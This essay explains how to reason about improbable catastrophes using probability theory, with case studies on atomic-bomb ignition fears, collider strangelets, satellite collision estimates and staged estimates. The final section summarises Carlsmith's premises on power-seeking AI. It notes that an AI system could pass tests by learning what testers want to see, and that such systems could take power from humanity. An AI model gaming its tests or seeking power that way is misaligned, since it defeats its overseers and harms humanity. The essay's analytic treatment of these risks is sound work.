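# How to reason about an unlikely catastrophe that has not been shown to be impossible

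## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Some disasters are very improbable but would be very large if they happened. Experts put the probability of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, for example, at about one in a billion per year, yet governments spend large sums on studying it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a rare event is worth examining because the loss would be so large. Governments make similar judgements whenever they license a new technology or decide which safety research to pay for.

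A new technology usually has no record of past disasters to count, so the person judging its risk has to work from arguments. Someone describes a way the technology could cause a catastrophe, and someone else replies that this is unlikely because several particular conditions would have to hold together. We will call this a narrow scenario, meaning a specific way for a catastrophe to happen that needs several conditions at once. The reply may be correct, but a listener makes a mistake if they conclude from it that the scenario will not happen and stop thinking about it, because nobody has given a reason to lower the probability from small to zero.

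Ordinary language makes this step easy to take. When psychologists ask people to translate "unlikely" into a number, the answers typically fall between 10% and 40%. In other experiments, participants see a chart of results, such as how long each of a batch of computer batteries lasted, and complete a sentence about what is unlikely. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reports that people in such tasks have used the word for values beyond the end of the chart, which had a frequency of zero. So the same word covers something that happens one time in five and something that never happened at all. People can also overestimate a small chance. In an earlier climate study that the paper describes, participants chose a sea-level rise with a 10% frequency as one that was "possible", and then put its chance at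 50%. These experiments show that words like "unlikely" and "possible" convey small probabilities poorly, but they were not about worldwide catastrophes and do not measure how often people wrongly dismiss a disaster.

Few adults would defend the mistake if someone put it to them directly, but young children would. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) found that four- to seven-year-olds mostly deny that anyone could own a pet peacock, and mostly deny that anyone ever has. Adults generally accept that improbable things can happen, but then go wrong in deciding what to do.

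The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that well-qualified commentators make this mistake too. He holds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* described warnings that AI might threaten humanity's survival as "fearmongering" and asked for discussion of present harms instead. Price asks whether people who dismiss such a risk have estimated the chance that they are mistaken, and whether they have checked that it is low enough to justify a dismissal at those stakes. He does not claim that the editors had the probability wrong. He also grants the strongest objection, which is that time and money are limited. A remote scenario may well deserve less attention than a harm already under way, but deciding that requires comparing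 the two, and people who say only that the scenario will not happen have not made that comparison.

### Four meanings of "it cannot happen"

*Varieties of Modality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) illustrates the many uses of "cannot" with examples that include these: nobody can be both married and a bachelor, nothing can travel faster than light, one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, and Fred cannot be the killer. Each can be true for a different reason: the meaning of a word, a law of nature, the state of aircraft engineering, and the evidence about Fred. When people argue about disasters, they often confuse four different claims.

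A disaster might be *logically impossible*. The philosophers Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner set out the standard definition, on which a proposition is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A famine in which everybody has enough to eat is logically impossible, but hardly any of the disasters that people seriously discuss are.

Another is that *known physical law excludes it*. A proposition is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, so a disaster that needed a signal to outrun light would be physically impossible. This is a far better reason for dismissal than improbability. But physical possibility depends on the actual laws, while physicists can only check a scenario against the laws as they now understand them, and may apply them wrongly. Ord and colleagues point out that a report declaring a catastrophe completely impossible establishes this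 only if its argument is sound, so the probability may still be above zero. Limits of technology are a weaker reason for dismissal. The sentence about London and New York is true only until somebody builds a faster aircraft, so a disaster that only today's equipment prevents is still physically possible.

A person may also *assign the disaster probability zero*. This describes the person's state of mind, which is complete certainty that the disaster won't happen. Or the person may *assign it a low probability*, say one in a thousand or one in a billion, and so still expect it not to happen but allow that it might. The listener's mistake is to hear a claim of low probability and then act on one of the other three claims.

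The difference between a probability of zero and a probability of one in a billion matters here, although it can be ignored for many everyday purposes. To understand why, we need to explain what such probabilities measure.

### Probability as a degree of belief

We can estimate the probability of a car accident or a coin landing heads by counting. The simplest version of the frequency view defines an event's probability as the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. This definition works badly for an event that has never happened and could perhaps happen only once, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, a leading defender of the frequency view, held that it is meaningless to talk about the probability of a single case. Anyone who agrees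 with him must say that a first-of-its-kind catastrophe has no probability, high or low, and that a safety report's estimate of one is no help.

The main alternative treats probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is given what they know. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) explains how to measure this without any record of past cases, by comparing the event with drawing a ball at random from an urn of red and white balls. Your probability for the event is the proportion of red balls that would make drawing a red one exactly as uncertain to you as the event. A probability of 1 in 100,000 means that the event seems to you exactly as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100,000.

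An older method defines your probability for an event as the price you consider fair for a ticket that pays one unit if the event occurs. This is difficult to apply to catastrophes because they can change how much you value the prize. In Lindley's example, after a nuclear explosion within 50 miles of you, you would hardly value a cash prize as you do now. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, and nobody would try to infer his beliefs from the odds he accepted. The urn avoids the worst of this problem if people can separate how likely an event is from how much they would hate it, which Lindley assumes they can, at least to begin with.

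Degrees of belief are personal, but that doesn't make every number as good as any other. They have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives "red or blue" a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities of "red" and "blue" will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which philosophers take as a sign of inconsistency. Lindley also observes that scientists who began with different probabilities usually come to agree as data accumulate. Evidence is less likely to produce agreement about catastrophes, because the data are thin and may stay thin. Two careful people can look at the same scenario and differ by a factor of a hundred, and they can make progress only if each shows how they reached their number.

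### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

A conditional probability, usually written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true. Lindley describes it as your belief about A when you know B or are assuming B for the sake of argument.

The urn shows how it works. Put in 100 balls, of which 20 are red. Five of the red balls have spots, and so do five of the white ones. The probability of drawing a red ball is 20/100. Given that the ball is red, the probability that it has spots is 5/20. Multiply the two and the result is 5/100, which is the proportion of balls that are both red and spotted. This is the multiplication rule:

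P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

One can count the same five balls from the other side. Ten balls in the urn have spots, and five of those ten are red, so 10/100 × 5/10 also comes to 5/100. Since the two products are equal, dividing both by the probability of spots gives

P(red | spotted) = P(spotted | red) × P(red) / P(spotted)

which comes to (1/4 × 1/5) / (1/10), or one half. Before anyone looked at the ball, the probability that it was red was one in five. Once somebody has seen spots on it, the probability is one in two. The formula is Bayes' rule, and it tells a person how far to shift a belief when a piece of evidence comes in. It also guards against a common confusion. The probability of spots given red is a quarter and the probability of red given spots is a half. Lawyers know the habit of swapping two such figures as the prosecutor's fallacy.

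### Why a belief held at zero cannot move

Let H be the hypothesis that a certain disaster is coming, and E any piece of evidence, however alarming. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and if P(H) = 0, then P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0.

The answer is zero whatever E is. In the urn, a probability of zero means that there are no red balls, and finding spots on the ball cannot turn it red. The one exception is when E itself had a probability of zero beforehand, because Bayes' rule then does not apply. If E could happen only if H were true, a person who gave H no chance also gave E no chance. When E happens, the formula requires dividing by zero, so that person has no rule for changing his or her mind, even though E shows that H is true.

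For this reason Lindley mentions a stricter version of the ordinary rule that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A person may assign probability 1 only to what follows logically from what he or she already knows or assumes, and therefore 0 only to what logic rules out. He calls this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Of the four claims above, only logical impossibility justifies a probability of zero. A scenario that known physics excludes should get a very small probability, perhaps an extremely small one. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces Lindley's own example, the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He advises giving it a probability of perhaps one in a million, since with a probability of zero, even samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts could not change your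 mind.

Statisticians sometimes express probabilities as log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false. In base 10, a probability of one in a thousand has log odds of about −3, one in a million about −6, and one in a billion about −9. Evidence changes log odds by finite amounts, so strong enough evidence can make any of these claims probable. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that a probability of zero has log odds of negative infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can raise.

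Philosophers have objected to rules of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a close relative, the requirement that anything possible should have a positive probability, and notes an odd result. A person who is 99.9% sure that a particular sentence rules the universe can count as rational, while a person who gives the idea no chance at all counts as irrational. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the rule as a guide to what to believe, but the rule only forbids assigning zero probability to anything short of a contradiction. It doesn't determine whether the probability of some disaster is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and it doesn't imply that every frightening scenario deserves public money. Cromwell's rule also doesn't resolve or strengthen the legitimate concern that tiny probabilities of huge losses can justify almost anything.

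### The worked example

All the calculations below use one invented example, with made-up figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Nothing in it is evidence about real soil microbes.

A company wants to sell an engineered microbe that farmers would add to their soil. Critics fear that it could cause a worldwide crop failure and kill a billion people. A team of biologists studies this fear and writes a report. They conclude that the catastrophe would need four things to happen within 20 years:

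- the microbe spreads beyond the treated fields;
- it survives in the wild;
- it reaches every continent;
- it destroys harvests before anyone finds a remedy.

The biologists put the probability of this whole scenario at 1 in 100,000. That figure is their stated estimate, the probability they give the scenario assuming their own reasoning is sound. They have not called the disaster impossible. If the company's spokesman tells a newspaper that the report proves the microbe cannot cause a famine, he makes the mistake with which this discussion began, perhaps without noticing.

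Someone now has to decide what to do about the microbe, which means answering several questions in order. What has the report shown, and about which scenario? How likely is the disaster after accounting for both the biologists' arguments and the chance that those arguments are seriously flawed? How bad is a probability of that size when a billion lives could be lost, and is there a level below which it should be ignored? If some research could make the disaster less likely, how much is it worth spending on that research?

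## What an argument against a scenario shows

The biologists answered the critics of the microbe with a number. Other answers are possible, and each would justify a different conclusion.

### Four kinds of reply

Suppose a chemist shows that the microbe could multiply as fast as the critics fear only by drawing more energy from the soil than the soil contains. This proof that the mechanism breaks a known law rules out the scenario, unless the chemist has the law wrong or has misapplied it. Such an error is very unlikely if the law is the conservation of energy, but much more likely if it is a rule of thumb about soil bacteria.

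A historian of farming might point out that farmers have spread similar microbes for fifty years without a disaster. This record supports an upper bound on the danger, because if the danger were greater, a disaster would probably have happened by now. It doesn't show how far below that bound the danger lies, and it depends on the old microbes being enough like the new one.

The biologists used a model to estimate that the famine is unlikely, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the model is right, this estimate is more useful than an upper bound, which would only limit how likely the famine could be. If the model is wrong, the estimate may be too high or too low.

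Finally, somebody might discover that salt water kills the microbe. The microbe then could not drift across an ocean, but it could still travel in the soil around exported plants. The objection is correct and rules out one version of the scenario. How much it lowers the total probability depends on how much of it came from drifting, which may be very little. An objection that showed one of the four conditions to be impossible would lower the probability more, since the scenario needs all four. Even then, a critic could ask about a similar scenario that doesn't need that condition, such as a famine on three continents.

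In real disputes, people mix these replies and then disagree about what they show together. Physicists have done this at least twice when arguing about whether the world could end.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, before the first atomic bomb tests, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory asked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might keep the fusion spreading. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) describes the Los Alamos report in which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was less likely still. They judged reactions involving protons in the steam that a bomb might raise from the sea to be even less dangerous. Their argument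 rests on well-established physics, so it comes close to proving that the mechanism breaks known laws.

However, they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, in which case their conclusions might not hold. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Kent finds nothing in their results that could be used to calculate one.

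In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the analysis was definitive. He said that no plausible process could create the conditions for ignition, so the analysis did not support any meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, since he knows of no attempt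 by Compton to correct her account.

Compton treated the report as a low estimate, while Bethe treated it as ruling the catastrophe out. Bethe's reading is much closer to what the report says, but it overlooks the possibility that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had left open. His reply also shows how hard it is to avoid probabilities altogether, because anyone who calls three in a million far too large must have some smaller figure in mind, however vague. Bethe could have offered that figure as his own degree of belief. Compton's mistake was to present such a figure as the result of a calculation.

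### Killer strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a worst case in which the strangelet would absorb and transform all the ordinary matter it touched and, after many years, the whole planet.

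Kent lists five things that would all have to be true:

- stable strange matter exists;
- strangelets with a negative electric charge can be stable;
- collisions at RHIC can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to matter;
- such a strangelet survives the collisions that slow it to rest;
- it then fuses with nuclei and grows, staying negative, in a runaway reaction.

He reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, although the last two would also be plausible if those three held.

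The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) used every kind of reply described above. The physicists argued from the laws of gravity that RHIC would not create a black hole, which was a separate fear. A black hole forms when a certain measure of gravitational strength reaches 1, and they calculated a value of 10⁻²² for RHIC even on very generous assumptions. They also pointed out that a positively charged strangelet would surround itself with electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does, and stop reacting. This argument covers every positive strangelet but does not apply to negative ones.

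They also made a low estimate from a model. Physicists had measured how often particles in lower-energy collisions stick together into clumps, and had found that each additional particle makes a clump about 50 times rarer. Each added unit of strangeness, by one estimate, makes it another five times rarer. Clumps of two particles are common, so a negative strangelet of 20 particles with 22 units of strangeness has a probability per collision of about

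0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Busza and colleagues regard this as an overestimate, since the model assumes that any clump of the right composition turns into strange matter. But they also say that a strangelet is so unlikely to be produced that it is difficult to build a reasonable model of the process. The calculation extends a pattern from small clumps to an object nobody has seen, and a figure like 10⁻³⁵ is of little use if the pattern fails somewhere in between.

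### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

It would be better to have evidence that depends less on theory, and cosmic rays supply some. They include heavy nuclei, and they have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. Busza and colleagues counted these collisions, then reduced the number heavily, because most strangelets made on the Moon would break up before coming to rest. For iron nuclei colliding at RHIC's energy this left the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ trials. If one trial in 2 × 10¹⁶ produced a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have met about one by now, and they took this as the highest rate compatible with its survival. The probability of disaster in ten years at RHIC is then at most

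(2 × 10¹¹) / (2 × 10¹⁶) = 1 in 100,000

The bound depends on which natural collisions count as a fair comparison. Iron nuclei collide far more often at lower energies, and if those collisions are just as likely to produce strangelets, the bound falls to 2 in 100 billion. Busza and colleagues took this figure very seriously because they thought strangelets would form more easily at lower energies. If only collisions of gold nuclei at RHIC's own energy count, so few have occurred on the Moon that the bound rises to 1 and excludes nothing.

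The lunar argument has another weakness. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target on the Moon, so whatever it produces tends to fly off fast and break apart. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so they might leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, and each destroyed star would look something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so dangerous strangelets must be rare. From this they calculated that the probability of disaster was below 2 in 100 million for ten years of RHIC, or below 2 in a million if strangelets consume stars and planets slowly.

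This argument has a gap too. Busza and colleagues noted that a strangelet might last long enough to start growing in matter on Earth but decay before it could drift into a forming star, so the stars would show no sign of it. Kent examined this and other ways around the bounds in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), but stressed that none weakened the theoretical case against strangelets. Dar and colleagues accepted that someone could always invent a hypothesis to escape an argument like theirs, such as a strangelet that is stable only up to about the mass of the Earth. That would require nature's constants to be tuned to one part in 10⁴⁹. They concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

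### A bound is not an estimate

Both groups derived their figures from the fact that something had not happened. Kent points out that a result of this kind gives only an upper bound, and the actual risk could be anywhere from zero up to that bound. If current theory is correct, the risk from strangelets at RHIC is exactly zero. People who quote "1 in 100,000" as the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth are therefore exaggerating what physicists found.

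The opposite mistake is to treat the bound as proof of safety. Dar and colleagues made this mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At the highest rate their bound allows, RHIC would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet in that time, so the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in the period would be about 63%. The bound doesn't imply that the actual rate is that high.

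According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven report gave bounds ten times weaker than the later ones, and described two of its bounds, about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he criticised such remarks, Busza and colleagues removed them and said they were not trying to decide how high a bound would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient without the bounds. Kent says this position may be defensible, but it differs from the argument the laboratory originally gave the public.

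In a note added in 2015, he guesses that the phrase came from an argument that excludes only near-certain disaster. The argument seems overwhelming because, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have met at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them all would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have met about one dangerous strangelet. Its chance of surviving would then be e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival would not be surprising. At the usual 95% level, the Moon's survival supports only a bound about three times weaker than the published one.

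Kent proposes testing a bound by asking whether we would be happy to go ahead if we knew the risk was exactly as high as the bound allows. If not, the bound is not enough by itself. He thought the RHIC bounds failed this test, partly because of how many deaths they would permit on average. A harmless experiment will fail whenever nature has not repeated it often enough to give a tight bound, so failing means that the case for safety needs something more, not that the experiment is dangerous. For RHIC, the theoretical arguments might be what is needed. Kent adds a caution about combining them with the bounds, because the bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions and one mistake could damage both.

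### What survivors can learn from having survived

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, by Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), points out that the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that Earth-destroying events are rare. Whether such events happen every ten thousand years on average or every ten billion, anyone alive to examine the record will find that the Earth has not been destroyed. The probability of that finding, given that someone is there to make it, is 1 on both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between them unchanged. By the same reasoning, the fact that no bomb test has ignited the atmosphere adds little to what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had already worked out.

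Some arguments from the past still hold after the correction. Tegmark and Bostrom recommend looking at objects whose destruction would have left the observers alive. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see stars more than ten billion years old. The supernova rate that Dar and colleagues used is evidence of this better kind, and so is the Moon's survival, provided that the Moon's destruction would not have destroyed the Earth too.

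The correction most weakens arguments about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy something else before it reached them. Busza and colleagues had dismissed this danger by arguing that cosmic rays would have triggered it long ago.

Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement argument based on the Earth's age. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, and if disasters often wiped out whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. From this they concluded that such disasters happen at most about once per billion years, and then that the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the replacement contains a fundamental error. Most of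 the disasters on their list would not wipe out a region before its planets formed. Hostile robots, for instance, would be likelier to attack existing planets than to wait for new ones to form. If a disaster can only strike an existing planet, a late-forming planet is as likely to hold survivors as an early one, so the Earth's age is not evidence of how often such disasters happen. The argument seems to keep some force for vacuum decay, which would destroy empty regions too. The original correction does not depend on the replacement.

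The correction for survivorship bias matters less when a disaster would leave more people alive. A famine that killed a billion people would leave billions of others to record it. So if similar microbes have been in use for fifty years and nobody remembers such a famine, that is evidence against the scenario, and critics of the microbe cannot dismiss it as survivorship bias.

### How ignorance can produce a low number

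Estimates from models can also mislead, in a way that engineers discovered while tracking satellites. When two objects are about to pass close together in orbit, an operator calculates the probability that they will collide and decides whether to move one of them. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how, beyond a certain point, worse tracking data lower the calculated probability of a collision.

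Suppose two objects have a combined radius R of 5 metres and the best estimate from the tracking data is a direct hit. If the errors in that estimate follow a bell curve, with a typical error of S in each direction, the computed probability of a collision is 1 − e^(−R²/2S²).

| Typical tracking error | Computed probability of collision | Computed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 61% |
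| 50 m | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 170 m | 0.043% | 99.957% |
| 500 m | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The objects are in the same place in every row. As the error grows, the calculation spreads the probability over a wider area, so less of it falls inside the small circle where a collision happens. The rest counts towards "no collision", because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Errors of hundreds of metres are normal in this work, so the calculation will usually give a low probability of collision even for two satellites on course to collide.

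Operators can respond by treating even small probabilities as serious. A NASA team treats any probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would catch head-on collisions. With a tracking error of 50 metres, which is ten times the combined radius in this example, it would catch 91% of them. At 100 metres it would catch 65%, and above about 170 metres it would catch none, because no possible reading would give a computed probability above the threshold.

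More uncertainty would be reassuring if it came from the satellites' motion. If two satellites are on a collision course, a random push from a faulty thruster will probably make them miss. A worse radar changes only what the operator knows, so the uncertainty it adds is no reason for reassurance. Balch and colleagues call this unjustified reassurance false confidence, and they prove that it affects nearly every method that expresses ignorance about a fixed quantity as a probability distribution. For a small enough region around the true value, the method will almost always give a high probability to the false claim that the value lies outside it. They recommend moving a satellite whenever the zones of uncertainty around the two objects overlap.

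Bayesians, who use probability to express degrees of belief, have a good reply, which several readers give in the discussion below *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an online essay about the result. Space is vast and satellites are small, so hardly any pair collides, and a person who knows nothing else about a pair should think a collision unlikely. Similarly, a person with no idea which lottery numbers will come up can still safely predict that their ticket will lose. The theorem is no more surprising than the fact that a bullet was almost certain to land outside a tiny circle that someone drew round its hole after the shot.

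The two sides are largely answering different questions, and confusing them is the prosecutor's fallacy again. Bayesians ask how many of the passes assigned a low probability end in a collision, while Balch and colleagues ask how many of the collisions were assigned a low probability beforehand. Suppose one close pass in 100,000 ends in a collision. An operator with useless data could assign 1 in 100,000 to every pass and be exactly right on average, but would also assign that probability to every pass that ends in a collision.

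The Bayesian reply works for satellites because people know from experience that collisions are rare, but a new technology has no such record. If the biologists reached 1 in 100,000 after years of field trials, the figure reflects what they learned about the microbe. If they reached it by listing many things an unfamiliar microbe could do and giving each a small share of their belief, it mostly reflects the length of the list. One can tell the difference by asking what figure the same method would have produced if the famine really were coming. If it would still have been about 1 in 100,000, the figure gives no reason to feel safer than before the biologists began.

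### When people read a low figure as an impossibility

People who round a small probability down to zero rarely say so, but there are often signs. One is that the technical report gives a number while the public statement gives only a word such as "safe" or "negligible". Another is that someone treats a bound as a guarantee, as Dar and colleagues did with their 500 million years. Sometimes a person accepts the figure but objects to multiplying it by the size of the loss, which leaves it with no more effect on a decision than zero would have. According to Kent, Alvaro De Rújula, one of those colleagues, told a magazine that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

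A decision that stays the same while the case for it changes is also a bad sign. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original Brookhaven report. He knew of no effort by the laboratory to seek authorisation again after the revision, and in April 2003, with the experiments under way, its website still directed readers to the unrevised version. Somebody needed to check whether the decision still held, even though a better case might well have led to the same one.

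One could ask the company's spokesman what probability of famine would have stopped the company from selling the microbe. If he has never thought about it, the biologists' estimate of 1 in 100,000 probably played no part in the decision, and the company might have issued the same press release had the estimate been 1 in 1,000.

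## Estimating a scenario that needs several things to go wrong

The biologists reached 1 in 100,000 by estimating the probability of each condition and multiplying the results. They gave a 10% chance that the microbe spreads beyond the treated fields, 5% that it survives in the wild, 4% that it reaches every continent, and 5% that it destroys harvests before anyone finds a remedy:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.00001

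None of these numbers is tiny. The product is small because there are four of them, and it is correct only if each number after the first answers a conditional question. The multiplication rule for two events extends to four:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

So the 5% for survival has to be the chance that the microbe survives in the wild given that it has already spread. The 5% for destroyed harvests has to be the chance that harvests are destroyed if the microbe is already growing on every continent. If the biologists instead estimated how likely each condition is by itself, they can multiply the estimates only if the conditions are independent, meaning none makes any other more or less likely.

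### When one condition makes the next likelier

Independence is hard to believe in this case, because a microbe hardy enough to spread is also likelier to survive. Imagine 100 microbes that all look the same to the biologists. Ten of them would spread and five would survive in the wild. If spreading had nothing to do with surviving, only one microbe in 200 would do both. But if hardiness decides both, the five survivors may all be among the ten that spread, and then half of the microbes that spread also survive. The later conditions can change in the same way:

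| Condition | Probability by itself | Probability given the earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads beyond the fields | 10% | 10% |
| Survives in the wild | 5% | 50% |
| Reaches every continent | 4% | 40% |
| Destroys harvests before a remedy | 5% | 50% |
| Product | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The right-hand product is a thousand times higher, even though the estimated probability of each condition by itself is unchanged. Those separate probabilities show only that the famine has a probability of at most 4%, because it cannot be more likely than its least likely condition.

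Dependence can also lower the product. If the microbe turned up on five continents, governments would start looking for a remedy, which might make the last condition less likely than it first seemed. The rest of the example assumes that the biologists asked the conditional questions and gave the low answers, so their stated estimate remains 1 in 100,000.

### Can a list of stages make anything look unlikely?

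Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people misuse this method so reliably that they should give it up. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives his main example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures he then had at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

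The entry lists several reasons why these estimates come out too low. Forecasters forget to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier stages. Those who remember still adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a person's mind much less than watching him win them. Forecasters also overlook ways of skipping a stage. Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that the contested convention Silver had listed as the sixth never took place. Finally, people tend to give middling probabilities, so a longer list produces a lower answer, and a sceptic can get a low number by adding stages. Someone who gives 80% to each of 20 stages gets about 1%.

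Trump's nomination does not by itself show that 2% was too low, since an event with a 2% chance happens one time in fifty. According to the entry, a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence that it was too low, because it suggests that Silver's later numbers did not assume Trump had kept winning.

Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky used one of Kaufman's estimates as an example of how badly the method can go. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it) would work for him, making every number conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, he gave little weight to the worry that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also looked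 for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and takes this as a reason to trust such predictions less.

Kaufman also points out that people routinely use staged estimates to predict what share of potential customers will buy something, and that these do much better than a single guess. That is good evidence for the method where someone can measure each step, as when a business counts how many visitors leave at each page of its website. Nobody can measure how often microbes that have reached every continent go on to destroy the harvest. Yudkowsky is right that the later numbers deserve the most suspicion, but his advice to abandon the method goes too far, because the arithmetic is sound and the errors he describes can be corrected.

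### When detail makes a story more convincing

People who don't break a scenario into parts can instead overestimate its probability. Suppose a critic says that a flood will carry the microbe into a river, a cargo ship will take it from the river's port to Brazil, and it will ruin the harvest there. This may sound more believable than the bare claim that the microbe will ruin a harvest in Brazil, since each detail helps the listener picture it. But it must be less likely, because the bare claim is true whenever the whole story happens, and would also be true if the microbe reached Brazil some other way and ruined a harvest. People who judge the detailed version more likely than the plain one commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

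Each error has its own check. A person who finds a whole story convincing can remove a detail and estimate again. If the shorter version seems less likely, the detail has misled them. A person who has multiplied the chances of a list of stages can merge two neighbouring stages and estimate their combined chance directly. The biologists' figures imply a 1 in 200 chance that the microbe both spreads and survives. If they would say 1 in 10 when asked about both together, at least one of their numbers is wrong, probably the conditional one. They could also imagine news that the microbe is growing on every continent and no laboratory has a remedy, then ask whether they would still give the harvest a 95% chance of being saved.

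### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of conditions to estimate one kind of AI disaster in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The disaster involves AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation, and seek power in ways their developers did not intend. He gave these probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises, for the period up to 2070:

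- it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build them (80%);
- systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%);
- some systems in use do seek power in such ways and cause enormous damage (65%);
- this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%);
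- that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith allowed another percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He later raised his estimate to about 10% or more, apparently without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Small increases in those figures could account for the change, since raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46% doubles the product.

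Estimating a single conditional probability can require a lot of argument. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that companies will use unsafe systems, given his third premise that safe ones are hard to build. He agrees that nobody would deliberately release a system that plainly misbehaves, but he thinks a dangerous system could do well in tests, perhaps because it has learned what the testers want to see. Companies would then find it hard to resist because it is so useful. As more developers become able to build such systems, it also becomes more likely that one of them is careless. As a reason for a lower estimate, he notes that drug companies compete fiercely too, and that regulation and legal liability may be what has kept their safety standards from collapsing.

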